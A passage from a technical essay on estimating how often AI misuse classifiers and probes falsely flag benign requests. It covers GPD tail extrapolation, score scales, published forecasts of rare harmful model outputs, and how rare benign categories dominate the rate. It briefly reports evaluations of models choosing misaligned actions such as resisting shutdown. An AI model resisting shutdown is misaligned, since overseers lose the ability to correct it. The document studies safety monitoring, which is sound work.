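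A bootstrap also works. Belzile and Davison describe a version that draws n new scores, taking those below u from the observed scores and those above it from the fitted GPD, then repeats the fit. The number of excesses varies between draws, as it would in new data. Both methods treat requests as independent. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) note in *Anomaly detection using surprisals* that dependence doesn't change the quantity being estimated but makes the fit look more precise than it is. If requests are grouped by user, the developer can resample whole users and refit the curve each time.

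### Choosing the level

A high threshold u leaves few excesses to fit. Lowering it makes the fit more precise but may bias it, because it brings in ordinary scores whose distribution may be largely unrelated to the tail.

Lowering the level improves precision less than one might expect, because the fitted curve then has to extend further to reach the threshold. For the same 20,000 requests and a true ξ of 0, this table gives the approximate factor by which the estimated FPR at the threshold can be off in either direction, with 95% confidence.

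| Scores modelled | Excesses | 95% margin, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 40 | 3.0 |
| Top 1% | 200 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Top 10% | 2,000 | 2.2 |

The formulas behind this table assume large samples, so the margin for 40 excesses is probably too narrow. But using 2,000 excesses instead of 200 only narrows the margin from 2.9 to 2.2, and it requires the GPD to hold across the top tenth of benign traffic. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the best threshold for estimating the top 0.1% usually lay between the top 13% and the top 10%. Their simulated distributions were smooth, whereas benign traffic is a mixture of request types, which is a reason to use a higher threshold.

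Three plots help with choosing the threshold u. If a GPD holds above u, the mean excess above any higher level v is [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ), so a plot of the mean excess against v should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A stability plot shows the estimates of ξ at a range of thresholds, and *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which they look constant. A quantile-quantile plot sets the ordered excesses against the values the fitted GPD predicts, and the points lie close to the diagonal if the fit is good.

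All three require judgement. The estimates in a stability plot come from overlapping data and get noisier as the level rises (*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, 2023). The mean-excess plot has the same problem. In the example, about 20 scores lie above u + 1.84. At that level, the mean-excess curves for ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.1, if they are equal at u, differ by 0.2, which is only slightly more than the standard error of the mean, 0.18.

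Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the level and found none entirely satisfactory. They applied many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padova over 139 years. Methods that fitted a GPD chose levels with 34 to 663 excesses, and their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the 100-year rainfall still fell between 108 and 125 mm, because differences in σ offset differences in ξ. Other methods, most of which assumed a heavy tail, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The agreement among the GPD fits is encouraging, but estimating the 100-year rainfall from 139 years of data requires hardly any extrapolation.

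A developer should also read the 200 requests above u before fitting anything, since there are few enough to check. Suppose four of them are really misuse, each scoring 8 above u. They raise the mean excess from 0.8 to 0.94, and an exponential fit then puts the threshold at u + 4.35. The realised FPR falls to about 0.4 in 10,000.

### Which scores suit the method?

Many detectors report a probability between 0 and 1, which is a bad scale for extrapolating the tail. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is usually better. Switching to it changes the extrapolation but not the detector, because both scales rank requests in the same order.

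Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ. When the probability p is small, it is roughly the exponential of the logit, so the probabilities have a heavy tail with ξ = σ. When p is close to 1, 1 − p is roughly the exponential of minus the logit, so the tail is bounded with ξ = −σ. If σ = 0.8, a fit to the probabilities could therefore give any ξ from −0.8 to 0.8, depending on how high the fitted probabilities are. The standard errors above no longer apply when ξ is below −0.5.

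Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, encountered this problem with Detoxify, a classifier that gives text a probability of being toxic. The data were four language models' continuations of 30,000 prompts, so they show how a classifier's scores behave, but not how a misuse detector scores benign requests. On the probability scale, the top 5% of scores gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, and a test of fit rejected the GPD for three of the four models. On the same scale, the top 1% gave −1.01 for one model. On the logit scale, the top 1% gave values from −0.18 to 0.00, and all four fits passed the test. Zhou attributes both errors, the large positive values and the −1.01, to the upper limit on probabilities, but the algebra suggests that the large positive values came from the lower part of the scale, where most of those scores lay.

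Even with logits, Zhou's estimates varied considerably with the level, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19 across the range. In a small pilot with 100 excesses, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fit passed the test. But with 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.01. An unlimited scale also does not guarantee a good fit, since the GPD failed at every level for a second score, based on how improbable the text was under another model.

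A language model's ratings from 1 to 10 cause ties when the developer ranks them. They also have too few distinct values to fit a GPD, and an extrapolated threshold above 10 would flag nothing. Hyndman and Frazier caution that some discrete scores have no GPD limit. Rounding to small increments is less serious, because the developer can treat each rounded score as an interval in the likelihood. If the model's probabilities for each rating are available, the log-odds of a high rating give a continuous score that may be suitable.

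Scores that are the maximum over a request's tokens raise a different difficulty. If the tokens' scores were independent, a request with 100 times as many tokens would have about 100 times the chance of exceeding a high threshold. An FPR of one in ten thousand for 100-token requests would become about 1% for 10,000-token requests. Extreme value theory has a parallel result for maxima, whose limiting distribution is

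P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

with the same ξ as the GPD for single tokens. Greater length shifts the location μ, and also changes σ unless ξ = 0. With an exponential tail and σ = 0.8, holding the FPR steady requires raising the threshold by 1.84 for every tenfold increase in length. Real tokens are far from independent, so the true shift is probably smaller and has to come from data. A single GPD fitted to requests of all lengths describes only that mix of lengths. The developer can fit separate curves for short and long requests, or average scores over tokens so that length matters less.

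### Exponential tails and normal fits

Fixing ξ at 0 leaves only σ to estimate, and its estimate is the mean excess. In the worked example, this cuts the standard error of the threshold from 0.43 to 0.26. A developer who splits the 20,000 requests into 200 blocks and fits a Gumbel distribution to the highest score in each block makes the same assumption, because the Gumbel is the distribution for maxima that corresponds to ξ = 0.

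The saving is worthwhile only if the tail is close to exponential at the levels that matter. Even with unlimited data, an exponential fit to the top 1% of normal scores gives a realised FPR of about 0.5 in 10,000, while the same fit to log-normal scores gives 2.3 in 10,000. Both distributions have ξ = 0 in the limit, and log-normal scores are the exponentials of normal scores, so they rank requests identically. The developer therefore could not detect the problem from the theory or the ranking.

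Gruffaz and colleagues test whether ξ is zero or negative and use the exponential curve if it seems to be zero. They rule out positive values because a heavy tail could push the threshold so far out that the classifier would be useless. This is the wrong choice for guaranteeing a maximum false-positive rate, because the actual rate can exceed that maximum if the tail is heavier than assumed. Hyndman and Frazier recommend leaning towards heavier tails. In their simulations, starting from a distribution with too light a tail made the false-positive rate inaccurate even in large samples, while starting from one with too heavy a tail did little harm.

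Fitting a normal distribution to all 20,000 scores is simpler still but usually much worse. The developer computes the mean and standard deviation and sets the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. Nearly all the scores used to compute these two numbers come from the middle of the distribution. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the actual FPR is 12 in 10,000. If they follow Student's t with four degrees of freedom, it is 31 in 10,000. Hyndman and Frazier tested samples of 1,000 from the t distribution and found that normal-based probabilities were far too small, while a GPD fitted to the top 100 scores gave probabilities close to the true ones. Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, abandoned a normal-based threshold for a paper-making machine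 because its sensor readings were clearly not normal, and used either the highest training score or peaks over threshold instead.

### What the assumption buys

Fitting the tail gives a narrower interval than counting flags. The table compares 95% intervals for the FPR at a threshold fixed in advance, based on 20,000 benign requests. The counting column uses the exact interval for the expected number of flags, or for zero flags in the last row. The other two columns use large-sample approximations with 200 excesses and a true ξ of 0. Rates are per 10,000 requests.

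| True FPR | Flags expected | Counting | GPD with ξ estimated | Exponential, ξ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6.1 to 15.4 | 7.0 to 14.2 | 7.1 to 14.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 to 3.6 | 0.35 to 2.9 | 0.52 to 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.008 to 1.3 | 0.04 to 0.26 |

At a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, fitting a GPD to 20,000 requests gives about the same precision as counting flags among 34,000. This gain is modest, and it depends on the strong assumption that the tail follows a GPD. Fixing the shape parameter ξ at 0 gives the precision of counting flags among 90,000 requests, but most of that extra precision comes from assuming the tail's shape instead of estimating it from the data.

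The assumption matters more the further the curve extends. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which describes a detector of hardware errors in matrix multiplication, fits a GPD to the top 1% of values and extends it to a rate of 2.4 in ten billion. The paper states that it uses the GPD because it is the standard model "and not because it fits these data". At that distance, a ξ of 0.1 instead of 0 would move the threshold from 17.5σ to 48σ above the level.

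None of these intervals allows for a tail that changes shape between u and the threshold, for instance because a rare kind of request produces most of the scores there. Only scores from that region can reveal such a change, and the example has about two beyond the threshold. Hyndman and Frazier suggest relying on counting once about ten observations are expected beyond the threshold. At a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, that takes 100,000 benign requests. With that many, the developer can set the threshold by ranking the scores and doesn't need the curve.

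## How accurate have such extrapolations been?

A limited literature search found no published test of GPD thresholds on a misuse detector's benign scores, at a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand or any other. The nearest evidence comes from two other problems. When researchers used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how often language models would produce rare harmful outputs, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. In anomaly detection, GPD thresholds set for false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% mostly produced rates within a factor of two of the target, but the worst produced a rate twelve times the target.

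### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked whether a small test can predict the worst a model will do over a much larger number of queries. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful instructions on the next. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. Even if a model refuses every query in a test, some queries have a higher p than others, and the highest values show how close the model came to failing.

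The method turns each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit. A p of one in a million gives −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, 50% gives 0.4 and 99% gives 4.6. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

A straight line on this scale means an exponential tail, so the method is close to peaks over threshold with ξ fixed at 0. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest score is −1.5 and the highest is −1.0, and that the line passes through both. The share of queries at or above a given score then falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, as the score rises by 0.5. At that rate, the share falls to 0.001% at a score of 0, so the worst of 100,000 queries should score about 0, which corresponds to a p of about 37%.

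To test such extrapolations, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

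The tail fit was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal fit by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The tail fit came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so its errors in the other 28% must have averaged more than three orders of magnitude. The tail fit was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For 10,000 deployment queries, the average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

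### The result closest to a false-positive rate

Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose p exceeds a fixed value such as 50%. Here p was the probability of a key word in the harmful answer. Behaviour frequency has the same form as an FPR, with p in place of the detector's score. The researchers drew 1,000 random test sets for each substance and forecast only frequencies below 1/n, where n is the number of queries in a test set. At such frequencies, a test set would usually contain no query with p above the fixed value.

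| Forecast | Tail fit: average error | Log-normal fit: average error |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 queries | factor of 7 | factor of 2,000 |
| From 1,000 queries | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| From 1,000 queries, averaged over many test sets | factor of 2.3 | factor of 8,500 |

The log-normal fit does so badly here because a modest error in how high the top scores are leads to a very large error in how often scores reach a given value.

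The tail fit did far better, but even a sixfold error, let alone a tenfold one, is too large for setting a threshold. A developer aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could end up with 6 in 10,000, which on the hypothetical service means 60,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000. The study also forecasts harmful outputs rather than false positives, and its queries came from a prompt designed to elicit harm, so its error rates may not carry over to benign traffic.

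Part of the error came from using only ten scores. Even if the tail were exactly exponential, a forecast of one in ten thousand from the top ten of 1,000 scores would be off by a factor of about three by chance alone. With the top 200 of 20,000, as in the worked example above, the factor would be about 1.3. The last row of the table averages over many test sets, which removes most of the chance error, so it is more relevant to a developer with 20,000 scores. The remaining error, a factor of 2.3, comes largely from tails that were not straight.

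In another version of the experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. The frequency forecasts were again off by a factor of six. For multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown, they were off by a factor of 11. The researchers gave no uncertainty estimates with their forecasts, so their results cannot show how often a 95% interval would have contained the true rate.

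### When real prompts replace generated ones

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts from *WildChat* that were marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among another 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

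They split the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds.

The noise comes from random variation in the highest scores, and with ten scores it pushes the forecast upwards on average. The method assumes that about 1 in 1,000 queries would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true rate is only about 1 in 1,800, so the fitted line is too steep. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Overestimating makes a detector's threshold too strict, which is an error on the cautious side.

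Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the highest scores then lie above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

The last term applies when the larger set contains a rare kind of input that the small set lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low. Real users' prompts are more varied than queries generated from one template, which may be why the method did worse on *WildChat*. Benign traffic is also varied, so a developer should take the *WildChat* results more seriously than the better ones on generated queries. However, Schwarzer and Niekum tested only forecasts of the highest scores, not of frequencies.

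Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model so that its highest scores lay closer to the line, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. The tail of a detector's score distribution also depends on its training, so the approach might work for detectors, but the paper did not test this.

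### GPD thresholds in anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors offer a more direct test, since their developers use the GPD to set a threshold and can then measure the false-alarm rate. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) did this on seven public datasets, training the detector on 60% of the normal points and measuring its false-alarm rate on the other 40%. The results below are averages over five random splits. The last column is calculated from the dataset sizes.

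| Dataset | Measurements per point | Realised rate, target 1% | Realised rate, target 0.1% | False alarms at 0.1%: expected, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 23, 2 |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 38, 27 |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 4, 7 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 18, 16 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 4, 6 |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 2, 8 |
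| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 2, 25 |

At a target of 1%, five of the seven rates are within 15% of the target. At 0.1%, they range from a tenth of the target to twelve times the target, although some of the counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

The GPD probably didn't cause the worst result, which was on Optdigits. The realised rate there was already four times the target at 1%, where about 30 of the 3,000 or so training points should lie beyond the threshold and extrapolation is unnecessary. Asadi attributes the problem to the difficulty of modelling normal data with so many measurements. The thresholds were also set using the scores of the points that had trained the detector. A detector usually scores its own training points lower than new ones, which tends to make the thresholds too low. On KDD-http, the fitted curve may have caused the error. About 34 training points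 should have scored above the right threshold, so setting the threshold by ranking the training scores would probably have come closer to the target.

None of these targets required a threshold beyond the highest score. Asadi writes that the method should in principle extend to rates below 1/N, where N is the number of scores, but did not test it at such rates. A developer with fewer than 10,000 benign requests would need the method to work in that range.

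Hyndman and Frazier tested the GPD on simulated data at a target of 1%, fitting it to the top 10% of scores. When that top 10% contained only ten scores, the actual rate was 1.3%. With 50 or more, it was within 0.1 percentage points of the target, and they suggest 50 as a rough minimum. The simulation counted flags among the same observations used to fit the curve, which is an easier test than predicting new ones. At a target of 0.1%, fitting to the top 20% of scores flagged too few observations when the assumed distribution had too light a tail. They recommend fitting to a smaller share of the top scores when the target rate is very small.

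Hyndman and Frazier's real examples show that the GPD and ranking can differ even within the range of the data. At a target of 1%, ranking flagged 20 of 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, and the GPD flagged 12. For 3,214 cricketers, however, the two methods gave nearly the same probabilities for the most unusual careers. Hyndman and Frazier suggest computing both as a check.

In the satellite study by Alcarria and colleagues, the system had a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly left 97.7% of normal data unflagged on one mission and 80.1% on the other, so its false-alarm rates were 2.3% and 19.9%. Neither figure is a fair test of the GPD, because each month's threshold was a weighted average of the previous month's threshold (95%) and the new GPD estimate (5%), and the system merged alarms less than six hours apart into single events.

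Researchers working on AI safety classifiers have studied different questions. Zhou used GPD fits to compare language models and did not check a predicted rate against new data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits curves for how the share of harmful cases that probes miss, at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, changes with model size and the amount of training data. These curves do not describe the distribution of benign scores further into the tail.

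### Should a developer trust the curve?

The main argument for extrapolating is that it uses near misses, which a count of flags ignores. Suppose two detectors each flag none of 20,000 benign requests, but one scores 40 of them just below the threshold and the other scores none close to it. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the false-positive rate, 1.5 in 10,000, though the second detector very likely has the lower rate. Hyndman and Frazier prefer the GPD when few observations lie beyond the threshold because it draws on all the high scores. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that recent evaluations of language models "lack resolution in the tail".

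The argument against extrapolation is that nothing in the sample shows what lies beyond it. Schwarzer and Niekum note that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. A good fit to the top 200 scores therefore doesn't rule out large errors further into the tail.

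This objection matters more the further the developer extrapolates. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest of 20,000 benign scores, they can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 1.5 in 10,000, whatever the shape of the tail. That bound still holds if they use the cautious GPD threshold whenever it is higher, so the GPD is needed only to justify the step from 1.5 to 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 requests, the same bound is 30 in 10,000, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 would rest almost entirely on the GPD. Given the evidence, extrapolating by a factor of about two is a reasonable risk, but extrapolating by a factor of 30 is not.

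### A test that a developer can run

A developer with one large benign set can check how well the method works on their own detector. If the set contains a million requests that the detector did not train on, about 100 of them will score above the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand. That is enough to measure the rate at that threshold to within about 20%.

The developer divides the million requests into 50 groups of 20,000 and treats each group as if it were the only data available. For each group, they fit a GPD to the top 200 scores, predict the FPR at that threshold with a 95% interval, and compare the prediction with the observed rate in the other 980,000 requests. If the tail follows a GPD, nearly all the predictions should fall within a factor of about three of the observed rate. If they are more spread out, or their median is well above or below the observed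 rate, the GPD does not fit the tail.

The intervals should contain the observed rate in about 47 or 48 of the 50 groups. If they are sound, six or more misses would occur less than 4% of the time. The direction of the misses also matters, because a developer relying on an interval entirely below the observed rate would have promised too low a false-positive rate. If most predictions are good but a few are far too low, the groups behind those few may have lacked a rare kind of request.

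The developer should also set a threshold from each group, using both the GPD and the highest-score rule, and measure the realised FPR of each threshold on the rest. Under the highest-score rule, the FPR is expected to exceed one in ten thousand in about seven of the 50 groups. The GPD is worth the extra effort only if it meets the target at least as often without missing more misuse, or catches more misuse at the same risk of exceeding the target.

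The developer has to fix the score's scale, the level and the fitting method before starting. Zhou compared tail shapes at five levels. At one of them, two language models appeared clearly different, with intervals that did not overlap, but the difference failed a check against neighbouring levels. A developer who tried several levels and reported the one with the best coverage could be misled in the same way.

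Drawing thousands of random subsets instead of 50 separate groups gives smoother averages but little new evidence, because the subsets share the same few extreme scores. Schwarzer and Niekum used 200 random splits of each set of 2,300 prompts, but these are far from 200 independent tests. Related requests also need to stay on the same side of a split. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts when 30% of its 7,725 queries are used to predict the risk from the other 70%. Those queries are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, and a split that put paraphrases of one query on both sides would make prediction easier. Going from 30% of the queries to 70% is also only a short extrapolation.

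If the predictions are consistently too low or too high, the developer can adjust them by the average error. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a similar correction in two artificial settings and reduced the squared error by a factor of about six at most, so it helps but does not make predictions reliable when the tail is irregular.

A million requests are enough to set this detector's threshold by ranking, so the test is mainly useful for later cases with less data. For example, it could help with a new version of the detector that has only 20,000 reviewed requests, provided that the new version's tail behaves like the old one's. A developer with 100,000 requests can run a smaller test, using groups of 2,000 to predict a rate of one in a thousand, but passing it would not show that the curve holds down to one in ten thousand. Random groups also come from the same period, so the developer should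 repeat the test using earlier requests to predict later ones, in case traffic has changed.

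## Why do a few rare kinds of benign request decide the rate?

A detector with a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand almost never flags recipes, emails or ordinary code. Most of its false flags fall on requests that resemble misuse, such as questions about poisons, and these may be well under 1% of traffic. In the example below, toxicology questions are one request in 2,000 but account for 60% of the false flags. If their share of traffic triples, the overall rate rises to 2.2 in 10,000, even though the rate for each kind of request stays the same.

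### The rate as a weighted sum

Divide benign traffic into categories that don't overlap. If w is a category's share of traffic and f is the FPR within it, then

overall FPR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. Here is a hypothetical mix with three categories:

| Category | Share of traffic | FPR in the category | False flags per 10,000 requests overall | Share of false flags |
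|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98.95% | 0.001% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Dark fiction | 1% | 0.3% | 0.30 | 30% |
| Toxicology questions | 0.05% | 12% | 0.60 | 60% |
| All benign requests | 100% | 0.01% | 1.00 | 100% |

On a service with 100 million requests a day, that makes about 10,000 false flags, including 6,000 on 50,000 toxicology questions. The overall rate greatly understates the risk for people who ask these questions. A student who sends 20 of them, each with an independent 12% chance of a flag, has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once.

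A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 50 toxicology questions, and six of the ten or so false flags would be on those questions. The binomial interval for the overall rate is still valid, because each randomly drawn request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag before its category is known. But six flags among 50 questions give a 95% interval of 4.5% to 24% for the false-positive rate on toxicology questions. That is too wide to predict the overall rate on a service where people ask about toxicology more often.

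The result is worse if the developer assembles a benign set from convenient sources and includes only ordinary requests. The detector would flag about one in 100,000 such requests, and a test on that many would give an upper confidence bound of 0.47 in 10,000. The developer would then claim a rate below half the target when the rate on real traffic is exactly at the target. The mathematics and programming datasets used to measure SingProbe's rate of 0.01% have the same weakness.

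A category can't add more to the overall false-positive rate than its share of requests. If it makes up one request in 100,000, it adds at most 0.1 in 10,000, even if the detector flags all of it. A category reaches the target rate by itself once its share equals the target divided by its FPR. Toxicology questions, with an FPR of 12%, would do so at a share of 0.083%, less than twice their share in the example.

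The developer can also use the sum to see where improvements would help most. Halving the FPR on toxicology questions would lower the overall rate by 0.3 in 10,000, three times as much as eliminating every false flag on ordinary requests.

### Changes in the mix and changes within a category

The share of toxicology questions could triple for ordinary reasons, such as a university's pharmacology course starting to use the service. At a share of 0.15%, these questions would contribute 1.8 flags per 10,000 requests, raising the total to 2.2. This is above 1.84, the upper end of the 95% interval for ten flags in 100,000 requests. The interval was correct for the earlier traffic, but it does not cover changes in what people ask.

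The total would also reach 2.2 per 10,000 requests if the share stayed at 0.05% and the FPR on toxicology questions rose from 12% to 36%, perhaps after an update to the model under a probe. In both cases, a sample of 100,000 requests would produce about 22 false flags, 18 of them on toxicology questions, so a developer who looks only at flagged requests can't tell the cases apart. They also need to count the toxicology questions that weren't flagged, because the sample would contain about 150 toxicology questions in the first case and 50 in the second.

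In general, the change in the overall FPR is

Σ (new share − old share) × old category FPR + Σ new share × (new category FPR − old category FPR).

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of changes within categories. If only the mix has changed, the developer can calculate the new overall FPR from the new shares and the old category FPRs. If a category's FPR has changed, they need fresh benign requests from that category, and possibly a new threshold.

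Anthropic's updates to Claude Fable 5 have both raised and lowered false-positive rates within categories. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic said its new cybersecurity classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Because coding is common, even a small increase there can affect the overall rate. If coding makes up 30% of traffic and its FPR rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the overall rate rises by 0.3 in 10,000, as much as dark fiction contributes in the example.

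For biology, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data, describing benign uses in more detail, and then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that this reduced flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine by 85%. Research questions in the life sciences still go to another model. The overall FPR could have fallen a lot or hardly at all, depending on what share of the false flags came from elementary questions.

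The same announcement reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The old classifier blocked requests to do this on purpose, so the 60% does not measure how much the FPR fell.

### How a tail fit can miss a rare category

Rare categories matter more as the threshold rises. Suppose the share of ordinary requests scoring above x is e^(−x). Another 0.05% of requests are benign but sensitive, and their scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 8.

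| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Sensitive requests flagged | Overall FPR per 10,000 | Share of false flags on sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 1% | 100% | 105 | 5% |
| 6.91 | 0.1% | 100% | 15 | 33% |
| 9.21 | 0.01% | 30% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 11.51 | 0.001% | 3% | 0.25 | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 4.61 to 6.91 removes 90% of the false flags on ordinary requests but none of those on sensitive ones. A developer testing at an FPR of 1% could ignore the sensitive requests. But at the threshold where 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests is falsely flagged, sensitive requests raise the overall rate to 2.5 in 10,000. Lowering the overall rate to 1 in 10,000 would take a threshold of 10.12.

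Now suppose the developer has only 1,000 benign requests and extrapolates from their highest scores. The sample has a 61% chance (0.9995^1000) of containing no sensitive requests. In that case, every score in it comes from an exponential tail, so the developer has no reason to doubt the fit. Ignoring sampling error, the fit gives a threshold of about 9.2, which results in a realised FPR of about 2.5 in 10,000.

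The sample has a 30% chance of containing exactly one sensitive request, with a score of about 9. An exponential fit to the top ten scores would then typically put the threshold near 10.8, for a realised FPR of about 0.5 in 10,000. That one request out of 1,000 changes the result by a factor of five.

The problem is much smaller with a random sample of 20,000. It would contain about ten sensitive requests, all among the top 200 scores, and the chance that it would contain none is about 1 in 20,000. A GPD still can't reproduce a curve with a second group of scores near its end. Fitted to the top 1% of a very large sample, it would have a ξ of about 0.07 and give a threshold of about 10.6. This threshold would be too strict but tolerable, with a realised FPR of about 0.6 in 10,000.

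More data does not help if its source lacks the category. The fit gives a threshold of about 9.2 whether the developer collects 20,000 ordinary requests or 20 million. Schwarzer and Niekum also listed missing kinds of input among the reasons that forecasts of language models' rare outputs were too low.

The rule of three also limits how common a missing category can be. If a random sample of 20,000 requests contains none from a category named in advance, that category makes up fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of all requests, with 95% confidence.

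Several categories may be missing from the sample at once, however, and the developer may not have thought of them. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their combined share of requests, which he credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of categories that appear exactly once divided by the number of requests in the sample. If a reviewer sorts 100,000 requests into narrow topics and 20 of these topics contain a single request, topics absent from the sample make up about 2 in 10,000 of all requests. Most of these requests probably have nothing to do with misuse, but in principle they could double or triple the overall FPR. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewer divides the topics.

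Fitting a separate curve to each category avoids mixing different kinds of score. But a random sample of 20,000 requests would contain only about ten toxicology questions, so this works only if the developer deliberately collects more of them.

### Security questions, conversations and long prompts

The Gemini probe study by Kramár and colleagues gives the most detailed published comparison of FPRs across kinds of benign request. It used four benign test sets:

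- **Ordinary prompts** are short coding requests.
- **Security questions** are short, harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach or asking for a review of code for vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled them.
- **Security conversations** are synthetic exchanges over several turns. They imitate attacks that become clear only gradually, but they never turn malicious.
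- **Long prompts** are coding requests from the ordinary set with whole software repositories attached, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

The table gives the FPRs of nine of the 16 classifiers in the main results. The first two are language models with a written prompt, and the rest are probes. The researchers designed a probe using AlphaEvolve, a system that searches automatically for better programs.

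| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Probe selected for further experiments | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
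| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Probe trained with attention, scored by maxima | 1.9% | 17.4% | 70.5% | 44.0% |
| Probe trained and scored by maxima, 20 heads | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |

All 16 classifiers flagged security questions roughly 5 to 50 times as often as ordinary prompts. The researchers had set the probes' thresholds using only ordinary benign prompts, none of which concerned coding, so these prompts were quite unlike the security questions.

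The long prompts contain the same kind of coding request as the ordinary ones, so the jumps in flag rate from 1.9% to 44% and from 1.1% to 82% occur within a single category of request. If one request in 1,000 were this long, long prompts alone would cause the worst probe to flag about 8 in 10,000 requests. Taking a maximum over tokens does not always cause the problem. The three probes with the highest rates on long prompts all do this, but so does the selected probe, which flagged only 1.2% of them.

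The paper does not give the sizes of the two security sets, but its reported rates suggest 61 conversations and 149 questions. All but one of the rates on questions are multiples of 1/149. If these sizes are right, the selected probe flagged seven conversations (95% interval about 5% to 22%) and ten questions (about 3% to 12%).

Such small sets leave the overall rate very uncertain. In the second set of results, with thresholds that put more weight on avoiding false positives, one probe flagged 0.04% of ordinary prompts and 6.0% of security questions. On a service with only these two kinds of request, security questions would cause half the false flags once they made up about 0.7% of traffic. At that share, given the interval for nine flags in 149 questions, they could add anywhere from 2 to 7 false flags per 10,000 requests, and testing another 33,000 ordinary prompts would not narrow that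 range.

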